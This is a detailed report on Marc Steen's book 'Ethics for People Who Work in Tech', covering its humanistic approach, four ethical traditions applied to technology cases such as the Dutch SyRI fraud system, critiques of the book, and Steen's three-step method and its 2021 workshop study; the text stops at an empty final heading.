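# Marc Steen's "Ethics for People Who Work in Tech" (2022)

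## The book, its author and its intended readers

Marc Steen's *Ethics for People Who Work in Tech* is an introduction to applied ethics for people who build, buy or manage digital technology. Steen is a senior research scientist at TNO, a large, independent, government-funded research organisation in the Netherlands. CRC Press, an imprint of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, published the 216-page book on 28 October 2022. The book's central claim is that ethics is an activity in which a project team reflects, inquires and deliberates while the technical work goes on. Steen calls this "doing ethics".

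References to the book date the same edition to either 2022 or 2023. TNO's profile *Marc Steen* gives 2023, as does the philosopher Andrew Rebera in *'Doing' technology ethics* (2023), his review for the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*.

According to its publisher, *Ethics for People Who Work in Tech* is for computer and data scientists, software developers, engineers and designers, as well as people in business, marketing and management. It is also for policy makers and people who buy and deploy advanced systems. Steen groups them together because they all help to create the products and services that shape daily life. For example, a government agency that buys an algorithm and uses it in its routine work makes choices about people's lives, even if nobody there wrote any code.

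Steen assumes that these readers already care about ethics. His slides for a data conference in Utrecht, *Ethics for people who work in tech* (2022), open with a show of hands on whether ethics is important in work with data and algorithms, and whether it is easy to integrate into a project. In Marco Ciappelli's podcast interview *Ethics for People Who Work in Tech*, Steen recalled that at his talks every hand goes up for the first question and down for the second. People who come to a talk on ethics are already sympathetic to the subject, so the poll is weak evidence about the industry at large. But the answers fit the reader Steen has in mind, who is willing to work on ethics but does not know how to begin.

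### From design engineering to ethics

Steen trained in industrial design engineering at Delft University of Technology. In *77. Doing Ethics with Marc Steen* (2023), he told Ben Byford, host of the Machine Ethics podcast, that students there learn to put people first and to treat technology as a means. He then worked for the electronics company Philips and for KPN, the Dutch telecom operator. After about ten years in industry, he took up ethics, doing doctoral research at the Dutch University of Humanistic Studies and defending his thesis in Delft.

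The thesis dealt with the ethics of ordinary design work. A designer may invite users to a focus group and still hear only what the project can use. Even a designer who listens well can act on the answers only within a brief and a budget. Steen used the work of French philosophers to ask how open a designer can be within these limits. At TNO he has since specialised in the ethics of data and algorithms, often in projects on justice, safety and security, and he has added a law degree from the Dutch Open Universiteit. He later held a fellowship at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, where he gathered ideas for a book on how citizens can use technology to live well together, according to the institute's profile *Dr. Marc Steen*.

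*Ethics for People Who Work in Tech* grew out of repeated requests from colleagues and clients, who knew Steen as "the ethics person" and asked him whether their projects were ethical. He told Byford that some of them saw ethics as a roadblock or a rubber stamp. He told Ciappelli that he found judging other people's projects "a silly task". He offered instead to organise a process in which the team would identify issues, discuss them with the people concerned, then decide and carry on.

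Steen has good reason to facilitate rather than give a verdict. A verdict would have applied only to the design as it stood that day and would not have helped the team spot the next problem. He compares his approach to a steering wheel, which keeps a vehicle on the road and gets it to its destination without a crash. But a steering wheel does not stop a vehicle, and a facilitator, who lacks the power to refuse approval, can only hope that the team itself decides to end a bad project.

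### Contents and tone

The book has 21 short chapters in three parts. The seven chapters of Part I cover Steen's humanistic approach, the meaning of ethics, whether technology is neutral, value and wellbeing, the trolley problem, privacy, and responsibility. The eight chapters of Part II alternate between a technology and an ethical tradition. Software for self-driving cars comes before consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, and cameras in public spaces come before duty ethics, which judges them by duties and rights. Smart devices in the home come before relational ethics, which starts from people's dependence on one another, and a social media app comes before virtue ethics, which asks which character traits people need to live well together.

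Part III has six chapters on method. After a general chapter on doing ethics in a project, Steen gives one chapter each to Human-Centred Design, Value Sensitive Design and Responsible Innovation, three established ways of bringing users, stakeholders' values and social effects into design work. In the following chapter, he asks what the reader's next project will look like.

The last chapter, "Exemplars", profiles people whom Steen finds inspiring. In *Ethics for People Who Work in Tech* (2024), a summary he wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he suggests that readers look up these people's talks, interviews and books and learn from them. This idea comes from virtue ethics, which holds that one way to acquire a trait such as courage is to study somebody who has it. The whole chapter is free on the book's companion website.

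The discussion of each tradition opens with a short piece of fiction. Steen told Ciappelli that he had a lot of fun writing these scenes, which he set out like a play or a film script. Typically, four people in a project meeting talk about deadlines and quality; one may be the lawyer, another the interface designer, another the client. According to Steen's summary, the scenes show how complicated doing ethics is and how awkward it can get, rather than a right or wrong way to do it. Dialogue suits Steen's view that ethics happens between colleagues, although invented meetings cannot show that the method works in real ones.

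Steen writes in the first person and addresses the reader directly. Four of the chapter titles are questions, among them "What is your responsibility?" Rebera points out that a passage on how people construct morality is followed by the question of how any of this is relevant to the reader's work. Steen presents his 25 years of experience early on and states his own views openly. He assumes little background in philosophy, keeps his treatment of individual thinkers brief, and supplies annotated notes for readers who want more. He also wanted the book to be hopeful. He told Byford that the draft was at one point becoming too critical of technology, and that he wrote a section about people's motivation to do good partly to correct that.

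### The arguments of Part I

Steen takes what he calls a humanistic approach, with "human dignity and human autonomy as starting points", a phrase Rebera quotes from the opening chapter. He places ethics within people and between them. A little later he writes that "people construct morality through social interactions and processes", and so rejects moral realism, the view that moral facts hold whatever anybody thinks. He told Byford that people made up human rights while looking for ways to live together well, and that these rights do not grow on trees or fall from the sky.

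Steen needs to explain more fully how these two positions fit together. If people construct morality, they have also constructed plenty of norms that put efficiency or obedience ahead of dignity, and knowing that people made these norms doesn't help a team choose which ones to start from. In the book, dignity and autonomy serve as commitments that Steen hopes his readers share. Most of them probably do, and that can be enough for a practical guide.

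Steen next denies that technology is neutral. He insists on calling technologies "tools", but he thinks their design partly determines whether they help or hinder people in living well together, whereas defenders of neutrality usually argue that a tool is only as good or bad as its user. *Technology ethics* (2023), a post he wrote for the publisher's website, gives the example of a police officer using an algorithm that puts a red flag next to the names of people it rates as likely to be violent. The officer will approach a flagged person differently. That person can rarely get rid of the flag, even after an investigation has shown the prediction to be false, so power moves towards the organisation that owns the algorithm. The flag affects the encounter even when the officer means well, and a different screen would affect it differently. This remains so even if, as a defender of neutrality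 could rightly reply, the police chose to buy the system and the officer chose to trust it.

Steen devotes a chapter to the goal of "creating value", which becomes ambiguous if technology shapes lives. Value can mean revenue or wellbeing, and he likes to ask for whom a project creates it. He connects this to the doubts many governments now have about using gross domestic product to measure how well a country is doing. In conversation with Byford, he said that business models and ideas of wellbeing come before a team does ethics, then readily agreed that a team could do ethics about those too.

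In Part I, Steen also maps knowledge as a tree with four large branches. Natural science looks for laws that hold everywhere and at all times; Steen's example is force equals mass times acceleration. Social science studies behaviour, which differs between continents and centuries. The humanities study products of the human mind, such as law, art and theology. Technology usually appears on such maps as an application of natural science, but Steen gives it its own branch because engineers and designers change the world as well as study it.

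Steen compares that fourth branch, normative ethics, to engineering to make technical readers feel at home. He argues that normative ethicists, who ask how people ought to act, do much the same work as engineers, because both look at the world, find that something is not quite right, and set about changing it. On his Utrecht slides he told his audience that they already "do ethics" whenever they try to improve something, and cited Aristotle's remark that every art and inquiry aims at some good. The comparison is sound in that nobody can call a design an improvement without a view of what is better, but it does less to show that engineers are good at forming such views. An engineer often receives the goal from a client and can test the result against a specification, whereas in ethics the goal itself is usually in dispute.

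In *Ethics as a Participatory and Iterative Process* (2023), an article for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Steen identifies two views of ethics as obstacles to his own: the trolley problem, where ethics means comparing outcomes, and the checklist, where it means complying with rules.

The English philosopher Philippa Foot devised the trolley problem in 1967. In it, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only onto one of two tracks, one with five workers on it and the other with one. Later versions put a bystander at a lever, or on a bridge beside a person whose body would stop the tram, and raise the question of why fewer people will push the person than pull the lever. Foot wanted to examine the difference between intending a harm and causing it as a side effect. Half a century later, the Moral Machine, an online survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,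 applied the problem to self-driving cars and collected 40 million responses on whom a car should spare.

The book has a chapter on what is wrong with using a survey of people's preferences to decide how self-driving cars should act. Steen set out his objections again in a later article, *The Problem with the Trolley Problem and the Need for Systems Thinking* (2024). One objection, which goes back to David Hume, is that what people say they prefer does not settle what anyone ought to do. Another is that a car could not act on the preferences even if they were sound, because the survey drew criminals with masks and loot and doctors with first-aid kits, while real pedestrians carry no such labels.

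His larger complaint is that the puzzle gives a professional only two options, to pull a lever or not. Steen asks why the tram had no horn, why the brakes failed, whether somebody had cut the maintenance budget, whether the driver got enough rest between shifts, and whether the company learned anything from earlier accidents. Each question concerns something that somebody could have addressed long before the tram reached the junction. He calls this approach systems thinking, which means looking at the application, the organisations around it and society at large, and moving back and forth between them.

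This is hard to fault as advice to engineers, and Steen concedes that Foot never meant to pose an engineering problem. But better brakes make forced choices rarer without eliminating them. Somebody still has to decide what a self-driving car's software should do when it cannot avoid a collision. Systems thinking widens the discussion but doesn't settle that question.

Steen uses privacy to illustrate the other picture, ethics as compliance. People who hear that he works on ethics sometimes ask him to help with data protection, and he answers that they need a lawyer who knows the European Union's data protection law. He told Byford that this law covers only one part of ethics. Rebera reports that in the book Steen regrets the habit of reducing privacy to data protection. A Dutch court case that Steen discussed with Byford shows what this habit can miss. Government agencies had used a system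 called SyRI to look for fraud among citizens, and the court stopped it because it breached the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may look for fraud, but they asked whether SyRI was a proportionate way to do so and whether a less intrusive method would work. A team that checks only how it stores its data may never ask either question.

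Part I ends with a discussion of responsibility, which Steen links to knowledge and to agency, meaning a person's power to act. In his view, people who know more bear more responsibility for what they do, and people with more agency need more knowledge to act responsibly.

### Why Steen avoids the word "AI"

The book concerns data and algorithms, or what many people call AI. Steen's summary says that he deliberately avoided that buzzword, but the publisher's description and the titles of several of his later articles use it. He told Byford that the term "artificial intelligence" directs attention to the imitation of people, and that nobody calls a spade an artificial hand or a bicycle a pair of artificial legs. He prefers to speak of tools, instruments and machines.

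Byford replied that a spade does not do its own digging. Steen answered with the example of ChatGPT, then a few months old, which he described as a machine for producing language because a person gives it words and it gives back more words. That was a fair description of a chatbot in May 2023. It fits less well now that software agents carry out long tasks between human instructions, which makes Byford's reply stronger.

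Steen has a better argument, which does not depend on how much a machine can do alone. He developed it after the book with three TNO colleagues, in *We need better images of AI and better conversations about AI* (2024). They write that pictures of humanoid robots and glowing electronic brains suggest that AI systems work independently of people, and that a sentence like "This robot will solve problem X" can give the same false impression in a meeting. Teams then overlook the staff, procedures and corrections that any working system needs. One of their examples is a team of two soldiers and five robots that has to search damaged buildings. A robot can climb stairs by itself, but the soldiers decide where it goes next, and their commanders are responsible for the larger decisions.

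## Four ethical traditions and the cases that illustrate them

In his summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Steen calls Part II, which covers four technologies and four ethical traditions, "the heart of the book". A team can view its project from each tradition's perspective without adopting any of them as a complete theory, and Rebera quotes Steen's advice to combine the traditions "according to what the project at hand requires". Steen explained all four cases again in articles in 2023.

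### Self-driving cars and consequentialism

Utilitarianism is the best-known version of consequentialism. Its founder, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, held that everyone's happiness counts equally. A carmaker that accepts this cannot consider only its customers, because a cyclist's broken leg matters as much as a driver's. Under utilitarianism, good intentions don't make up for a product that leaves people worse off.

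In *Ethics as a process of reflection and deliberation*, the first of three essays for Computer Weekly, Steen begins by asking what problem self-driving cars solve. He points out that public transport also offers two benefits that might be claimed for them, greater safety and a chance to rest while travelling. A consequentialist has to compare a project with the realistic alternatives, including those the company behind it doesn't sell.

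The team also has to decide whose gains and losses to count. It will surely count the owner's, but Steen also asks about cyclists, pedestrians, and the workers who mine the rare minerals in the car. He imagines cars that communicate with traffic signals, so that ambulances get priority at junctions. A manufacturer could use the same network to sell owners of expensive cars access to exclusive rush-hour lanes. Those owners would benefit, but the team would also have to count the people stuck in traffic beside them.

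In *Ethics as a Participatory and Iterative Process*, Steen describes externalities as effects that economists "choose to ignore". This is unfair to economists, who use the word for costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, often to argue for a tax or rule that corrects the problem. Steen calls for much the same remedy, regulation that makes companies include these costs.

Even a complete list of effects doesn't settle who should bear them. In his post for the publisher, Steen notes that many benefits of a self-driving car go to the driver while harms may go to other people. Simply adding up the effects hides this. If drivers gain ten units of wellbeing and pedestrians lose four, the total rises by six, however badly off the pedestrians already were. Steen tells readers to use their "sensitivity for justice". Some consequentialists would instead give extra weight to losses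 among the worst off, but somebody has to choose that weight. Steen also doesn't say where a team should stop counting effects. A team could trace a car's supply chain for years, so in practice it has to decide which effects to include and be ready to defend that decision.

### Cameras in public spaces and duty ethics

Duty ethicists set limits on what anyone may do to increase the total good. Immanuel Kant, the German philosopher most closely associated with the tradition, argued that people must never treat others merely as means. A right protects a person because it still holds when breaking it would benefit everyone else. If constant surveillance of one street prevented a few thefts, its residents could still object that the city was using them.

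Steen's case is a municipality that puts cameras in public spaces, with software that recognises number plates and faces. The municipality has a duty to keep people safe and a duty to respect their privacy. Steen hopes it can fulfil both through privacy-enhancing technologies and data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal data than the purpose requires. For example, a camera that warns of dangerous crowding can count heads without storing faces. Many people assume that the municipality has to choose between safety and privacy. Steen compares this to the choice campers had in the 1970s between a spacious but heavy tent and a light but small one, before light fabrics and flexible poles made it possible for a tent to be both spacious and light.

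The tent is a good prompt for engineers, but not every conflict can be resolved this way. A city that wants to find one suspect in a crowd has to scan everybody's face. Deleting the non-matches at once reduces the intrusion but doesn't remove it.

Steen adds three tests for public-sector projects: legitimacy (whether the system's goals are proper), effectiveness (whether the system can help achieve them), and proportionality (whether the harm, such as the loss of privacy, is in proportion to the benefit). It makes sense to apply them in that order. If the cameras don't make the square safer, the city has no benefit to weigh against the loss of privacy and doesn't need to assess proportionality.

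### Smart devices at home and relational ethics

Steen argues in *Alternative perspectives*, the second Computer Weekly essay, that Bentham and Kant both held an Enlightenment view of people as separate individuals who look at the world objectively and calculate. Relational ethicists challenge that view, and some of them developed an ethics of care in the 1980s. Rebera reports that the book also surveys approaches from Africa, Australasia, South America and Asia.

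Relational ethics is especially useful for helping a team notice harm that has no obvious victim. When a family spends the evening looking at separate screens, nobody's rights are violated and each member may be having a good time, but their relationships may still have suffered. Steen wants designers of smart home devices to consider this. He says that companies typically design these devices to grab and hold attention, and that using them wears away people's ability to interact with others, though he grants that much depends on how people use them. Whether a particular device makes a household talk less is an empirical question, and he cites no studies of it in the article.

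Relational ethicists also ask who gains power. Steen's example in the Computer Weekly essay is augmented-reality glasses, which project images over the wearer's view of the street. A person facing the wearer can't tell whether the wearer is filming, listening or watching something else. The wearer may start to treat other people as objects to photograph or ignore. The pictures probably end up with a large technology company, which can use them to train AI systems and then show the wearer more personalized advertising. The people in the pictures haven't agreed to any of this, while the wearer has at least clicked "OK".

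### A social media app and virtue ethics

Virtue ethicists ask what kind of people we become through what we repeatedly do. For Aristotle, a virtue is a disposition that people acquire by practice, and it lies at a suitable point between two faults. In Steen's example of courage, a bystander sees someone beating up another person. A strong bystander who stays out of it is a coward, while a weak one who steps in is rash and would show courage by keeping a distance and calling the police. The right act depends on the person and the situation, so virtue ethicists emphasise judgement and experience. Steen adds that the aim is a society in which people live well together, not just private self-improvement.

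Steen picks self-control, empathy and civility as the virtues for a social media app. He uses "civility" as the philosopher Shannon Vallor does, to mean the ability to discuss common problems and act on them together, rather than politeness. Notifications and automatic previews make self-control harder to practise. For example, a user who planned only to check email ends up spending half an hour on YouTube.

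Steen proposes an app that asks users what they want to do and for how many minutes. When the time is up, it suggests that they do something else. It could also ask whether they are sure a post is truthful before they share it, or suggest a deep breath before they send a message in strong language.

A company that relies on advertising would lose money on this timer, because it can't show advertisements to people who aren't using its app. Steen therefore suggests an app that people pay for. The company could then earn the same from a customer who stays ten minutes as from one who stays two hours. But it would still have a reason to encourage use, because subscribers who rarely open an app tend to cancel. Charging also excludes people who can't afford the fee. And the developer who thinks of the timer usually has no say over how the company makes its money.

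Virtue ethics also applies to the people who build the app. They may need courage to raise a problem in a meeting, or self-control to omit an attractive feature that others could misuse. Steen advises them to choose one virtue and look for occasions to practise it, for example by asking an open question or inviting a colleague they would normally leave out.

### One case from four sides: an algorithm that flags welfare fraud

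Steen has discussed fraud-detection algorithms in several places, usually from one or two perspectives at a time. The four-part analysis below is this report's own combination of those examples with the record of the SyRI case.

For a consequentialist, the benefit is that the agency finds more fraud with less work. Steen weighs this against the cost of building the algorithm and regularly checking and adjusting it. The most serious harm comes from false positives, where the algorithm flags people who have done nothing wrong. Steen cites the thousands of Dutch parents whom the authorities wrongly suspected of fraud, and the enormous effort needed to correct such errors.

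False positives can outnumber correct flags even when an algorithm seems accurate. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 benefit recipients commit fraud, and that an algorithm catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the honest recipients. It flags 900 fraudsters and 4,950 honest people, so about 85 per cent of the people it flags are innocent. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever fraud is rare.

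In duty ethics, the state must spend public money carefully but also respect citizens' private lives. These duties conflicted in SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which a Dutch court stopped under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how the system worked. Public bodies sent their files to an information bureau, which replaced names with codes, combined the files and compared them with a risk model. The bureau then restored the identities in the suspicious cases and sent these cases to the ministry for further review. One official example of a warning sign was a bank balance that rose sharply within a year. The government kept the actual model secret because it feared that fraudsters would adapt to it.

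The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that the state had a pressing need to act against fraud. But the law behind SyRI allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check whether SyRI was proportionate or whether it singled out people for their low income or migrant background. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The judges ruled that the law did not strike a fair balance and had no binding effect. Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, reports that the government did not appeal.

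Steen correctly describes the case as a judge weighing the duty to fight fraud against the right to privacy. The outcome, however, depended on SyRI's secrecy and weak safeguards, and a more open system might have survived. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius likewise conclude that little can be inferred from the judgment about automated fraud detection in general. The court was less strict than Steen about effectiveness. When the claimants argued that SyRI had produced no results, the judges replied that the state did not have to prove its effectiveness in advance. A team applying Steen's test would have had to consider before starting whether the system would work.

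Relational ethics draws attention to the meeting between official and citizen. In his post for the publisher, Steen extends his example of the police officer's red flag to a tax inspector looking for fraud. A routine question about an address can turn into an interrogation. Under SyRI, the citizen might not know why, because the law did not require anyone to tell people that they were the subject of a risk report. The ministry could keep the report for up to two years and share it with the police on request. The Hague District Court held that such a report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed. It was very hard for citizens to answer a suspicion that only the official knew about.

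A virtue ethicist would focus on the people who build and use the system. A developer needs a sense of justice to ask who lives in the districts under investigation, and courage to raise the question when a deadline is close. An inspector needs enough fairness and patience to treat a flag as a reason to look into a case, and to listen to the person's explanation. These virtues might have softened SyRI's effects, but citizens could not have gained access to the secret model without a change in the law.

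### ChatGPT and Steen's ranking of AI risks

Steen applied the four perspectives to ChatGPT at the Big Data Expo in Utrecht on 12 September 2023. Under consequentialism, he listed benefits, such as better work for some people and help for writers, and harms, such as lost jobs for others and more disinformation. Under duty ethics, he suggested that developers have a duty to provide users with quality and reliability, as producers of food and medicine do. Under relational ethics, he mentioned the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s program, which is people's tendency to see a mind in a simple chatbot. Under virtue ethics, he asked whether ChatGPT helps or hinders honesty and self-control.

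In his third Computer Weekly essay, *Ethical perspectives on ChatGPT*, Steen narrowed the question to how journalists can use it, because he thinks an analysis works best when it is specific. An editor can act on this narrower question by deciding how reporters may use a chatbot and who checks the result, whereas "more disinformation" is a complaint about a whole technology.

According to TNO's listing, Steen and three colleagues wrote a longer study of ChatGPT for the 2025 volume of *AI and Ethics*. They combined the four perspectives with seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group, including privacy, transparency and accountability. Duty ethics proved useful for all seven, which didn't surprise them because the expert group had drawn on law. Relational and virtue ethics added little on technical robustness. They had also noticed that people in industry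 often talk about outcomes and obligations but much less about relationships and virtues, and hoped their approach would correct this. They left stakeholder dialogues and decisions for other work. The study therefore shows that the perspectives can produce a rich list of issues, but not that using them would change what a team builds.

In a conversation with Byford on 3 May 2023, a few months before the Utrecht talk, Steen said that discrimination and disinformation were real dangers "way before" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. He pointed out that researchers had been describing discriminatory algorithms for at least ten years, and said he had read that day about AI-run sites publishing thousands of news articles to sell advertising.

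This argument about timing was a good reason to act immediately on harms that were already occurring. But it left out any comparison of how severe the different dangers could become, and it becomes weaker as AGI gets closer. A team that builds a fraud detector has to deal with discrimination in any case.

### Objections to the combination and to the treatment of virtue

Rebera finds a tension in what he calls Steen's "buffet" approach. Steen tells readers to combine the perspectives but not to confuse them, and Rebera objects that the book doesn't clearly explain what confusing them would mean. In their ChatGPT study, Steen and his colleagues gave the example of a team that tries to calculate how much one group's right is worth compared with another's, which would misuse both consequentialism and duty ethics.

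The example helps, but Steen's own proportionality test comes close to the same mistake, because it weighs the infringement of a right against a system's benefits. The best defence of the test is that a judge who applies it asks whether the state has a good enough reason to interfere, without converting privacy and public money into a common unit. Readers new to ethics could easily miss this distinction.

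The traditions are harder to apply when they lead to different conclusions. A fraud detector might save far more than it costs and still violate a right. Steen does not rank the traditions, but leaves the team to resolve such conflicts through deliberation. This lets the team take the details of each project into account, but it also allows a team that wants to go ahead to favour whichever tradition supports that decision.

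Rebera also observes that only the chapters on consequentialism and duty ethics have a section on limitations. Relational ethics needs one too, because people who reason from their relationships may, for example, favour those close to them over strangers, which would be a serious fault in a benefits office.

Rebera names two objections to virtue ethics that are missing from Steen's book. The first is the situationist critique, which he illustrates with the work of the philosopher John Doris. It holds that character influences behaviour less than virtue ethicists suppose, and that circumstances such as a person's mood or the presence of an authority figure influence it more. In a project meeting, for example, a developer who is brave among friends may say nothing in front of the client. The second objection is that full virtue is rare. Steen tells readers who find the word "virtues" old-fashioned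 to think of "superpowers", and Rebera asks whether it is realistic to strive for those. He doubts that people with half-formed virtues will make better decisions than people who simply think about consequences, duties and rights.

Steen told Byford that virtue ethics is his favourite because it is hopeful, since virtues are habits and people can learn better ones at any age. He also values its focus on what professionals themselves can do. He said Vallor's book *Technology and the Virtues* inspired him to write his own. Vallor argues that consequences and duties are hard to work out while a technology is still emerging, so people need good character to deal with what they cannot foresee. In *Virtue Ethics for Responsible Innovation*, Steen, Sand and Van de Poel (2021) similarly recommend virtue ethics for dealing with the uncertainty and moral complexity of innovation.

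Vallor's argument is strongest at the start of a project, because a product's outcomes and the rights it affects are easier to see once people use it. Even then, not knowing how people will use a product means not knowing which virtues it will encourage. Steen's point about habits is a fair answer to the worry that virtue is rare, because a developer can become a little braver without becoming a hero, but it doesn't answer the situationists. One habit he described to Byford, keeping his phone out of the bedroom, works largely by changing the situation so that he needs less self-control.

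## The three-step method and the evidence for it

A project team can also change its own circumstances by giving ethical questions a fixed place on the agenda, so that a developer needs less courage to raise one in front of the client. Steen's three-step method provides that place. The team identifies issues, holds dialogues about them, and then makes decisions, tests them and adjusts.

Steen writes in the book that doing ethics should involve feeling and action as well as thinking (quoted in de Kreek, 2023, *ThingsCon Salon on doing ethics*). Rebera reports that Steen treats ethical knowledge as a kind of skill, more like asking pointed questions than having answers.

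This fits Steen's claim that people construct morality together. If there are no moral facts to look up, a team can't get the answer from an expert and has to work it out with the people its project affects. A reader who believes in moral facts can still use the method, because talking to those people is a good way to find out what would harm them. But Steen's view makes the choice of participants especially important. If a few police technologists sincerely agree on a design that the people under surveillance would reject, their agreement does little to justify it.

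### Ethics as a steering wheel

Besides the roadblock and the rubber stamp, Steen mentions people who picture ethics as a judge wagging a finger. All three images describe something that happens only once, whereas a driver uses a steering wheel for the whole journey.

A single ethics approval comes either too early or too late. Early in a project, the team can still change almost anything but knows little about the effects. By the time it knows more, changes have become difficult. Steen, Neef and Schaap (2021), in *A Method for Rapid Ethical Deliberation in Research and Innovation Projects*, cite this problem, the Collingridge dilemma, as a reason not to leave ethics until a project has delivered its results. A team that keeps returning to the same questions can use what it learns while it can still change course.

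De Kreek describes an "ethical leaflet" that Amsterdam's civil servants write for a new technology, listing its side effects as a medicine leaflet would. They begin by asking why the municipality is pursuing the technology at all. If they can't reduce the harms to an acceptable level, they have to return to an earlier step or abandon the technology. Steen's articles on the three steps contain no equivalent rule.

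### From issues to decisions

Before the first step, the team has to agree on what it is discussing. Steen writes that this may be only a sketch, a paragraph or a storyboard in the early stages, and a prototype and specifications later. The team then collects its issues. In *Ethics as a Participatory and Iterative Process*, Steen says that a handful works best, so a team with more should cluster them and a team with fewer should keep looking.

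One of Steen's examples is an algorithm that helps mortgage advisers work out what kind of mortgage a customer can get. The team might raise three issues: the advisers' job satisfaction, their autonomy and their customers' experience. It would discuss these internally first, which is easy to do in a project meeting, and then with advisers and other people outside the team. If advisers say they would feel unable to contradict the algorithm, the team could add a button for overruling it, try it in one branch, and count how often advisers use it.

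Steen suggested to Byford that a team might try such a change for two months, monitor the results and modify the feature. He expects decisions to be provisional and the early rounds to produce more precise questions rather than final answers. A team cannot investigate "Is our algorithm ethical?" until it narrows the question to something like "Do our advisers feel free to disagree with the algorithm?"

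Small trials suit some problems better than others. Two months in one branch may be enough to find out whether advisers use a button, but not whether the algorithm treats a small minority of customers unfairly, because too few of them will have come in. Trials can also harm people. A fraud detector that a city tries out in one district still puts innocent residents there under suspicion.

Steen advises the team to zoom in and out during the discussions. If members are absorbed in the details of a screen, somebody should ask about the business model behind it. If they are talking about fairness in the abstract, somebody should ask which option on the screen would make the product fairer. Steen suggests running the whole process as either a two-hour workshop or a recurring item in the monthly project meeting, with regular visits from outside experts.

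Steen counts accountability among the main benefits, since the team can show that it looked at the issues, discussed them with various people and took measures. This helps anyone who later has to investigate a failure. But meeting notes can become the rubber stamp he wanted to avoid if the team keeps them mainly to show that it held the meetings.

Steen acknowledges that the process can be uncomfortable. He gave Byford the example of a team six months into a project, with two months to go, when somebody questions the assumptions in the brief. Colleagues may well ask why this has to come up now.

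### What the method takes from three schools of design

Steen's willingness to reopen the brief comes from Human-Centred Design (HCD), in which designers work in repeated rounds with the people who will use the result. He uses these rounds to go back and forth between defining the problem and finding a solution. He told Byford that this movement is at the core of the book, and that teams can get it wrong by keeping every option open in every meeting and getting nowhere, or by rushing forward without ever asking a question. Rebera notes that Steen also warns readers about colleagues and organisations that prefer to work linearly.

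The method takes its attention to stakeholders' values from Value Sensitive Design (VSD). VSD practitioners identify the stakeholders and the values that matter, study those values through interviews or workshops, and examine how technical choices support or obstruct them. People can disagree about a value even when they use the same word for it. In Steen's example, two people discussing a sport utility vehicle both say that safety is important, but one means the safety of the people inside it and the other the safety of cyclists and pedestrians.

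If a conversation about values stays too abstract, Steen recommends asking what the product would enable people to do, such as live in good health or have a meaningful job. This makes designs easier to compare, but doesn't settle whose values should come first. According to Rebera, Steen acknowledges this difficulty in the book and adds that values can change or get lost during a project.

Steen takes four habits from Responsible Innovation (RI). Anticipation means thinking ahead about possible effects, and responsiveness means being willing to change the project because of them. Diversity means involving people with different backgrounds and kinds of knowledge, and reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions. The steps give opportunities to practise all four, but a team could complete every step and still practise none of them well.

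Diversity is probably the most demanding of the four. Steen and Nauta (2020), in *Advantages and disadvantages of societal engagement*, studied an attempt to bring more civil society organisations into the councils that advise TNO's units on strategy. Council members from such organisations rose from 4 out of 58 to 10 out of 79. In interviews, the units' directors valued the outside view but also mentioned the extra work, the difficulty of managing expectations and the risk to TNO's reputation. One director decided against inviting a somewhat activist group, partly for fear that it would attend a few meetings and then leave with a public protest. The project's staff had also advised against inviting activist organisations and preferred ones that would engage in constructive dialogue.

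These councils discuss strategy, not individual products, but a project team choosing its stakeholders will feel the same temptation. Meetings are easier with polite outsiders, but if the team invites only them, it may not hear the strongest objection until the matter is in court.

### The 2021 study of Rapid Ethical Deliberation

The closest thing to a test of the method is the 2021 study by Steen, Martijn Neef and Tamar Schaap, all of TNO. They had noticed that many colleagues thought of ethics as vague, slow and bad for creativity. Existing methods didn't help much. Ethical Impact Assessment, for example, has several pages of questions for each stage. The researchers borrowed from it and three other methods, including VSD, to create Rapid Ethical Deliberation (RED), a format short enough for busy people.

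RED begins with an intake of about 30 minutes, several days before the workshop. One or two members of the project team explain the project to one or two facilitators. They also agree that the team is responsible for the content and any follow-up, and the facilitators for the process.

The workshop takes about 60 minutes, ideally with the same people. The team members first describe the problem they want to solve and explain a possible solution to the facilitators in practical terms. They then name potential ethical issues, using a published list of values if necessary, and discuss them from the same four perspectives as in the book. The facilitators have a short set of questions for each perspective. For example, they ask how benefits and harms are divided between groups, whether the organisation has a mandate for what it wants to do, which virtues the users will need, and how relations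 between police officers and citizens might change. At the end, the team writes down its conclusions, open questions and next actions.

Steen and colleagues tried this with four TNO projects on public safety and police work. They took notes, asked the participants to review them, and looked for "aha" moments, in which participants saw their project in a new way or had a creative or strategic idea. The following perspectives produced such moments.

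| Project | Consequences | Duties and rights | Virtues | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' arrests of suspected child sex offenders | | Yes | Yes | |
| Dashboard for a police intelligence centre | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Early detection in neighbourhood watch groups | | Yes | Yes | |
| Assessing young people's risk of sliding into crime | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Number of projects | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

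The first project concerned citizens who lure suspects to a meeting and arrest them, often violently, which is a problem for the Dutch police. These citizens can call the police only once the suspect has arrived, and the violence may start before officers get there. By comparing the citizens' informal sense of duty with the formal duties of the police, the participants had the idea of planning the handover in advance. One participant committed to discussing this idea with the police.

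In the second workshop, the team was exploring software to gather background information while officers were on their way to an emergency. The team concluded that the system should help operators notice their own biases, so that they wouldn't follow its output unthinkingly. The third team wanted to let an algorithm monitor neighbourhood WhatsApp groups for signs of trouble, but realised that it didn't know which police task this belonged to. Different police tasks, such as criminal investigation and emergency assistance, come with different mandates.

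Virtues proved useful in three of the four workshops, which is encouraging because people in industry seldom discuss them. But the facilitators asked about virtues every time, and the researchers themselves decided what counted as an "aha" moment. With so few workshops, a count of three is only one workshop more than a count of two, so the table doesn't show which perspective works best.

### A worked example: support or repression?

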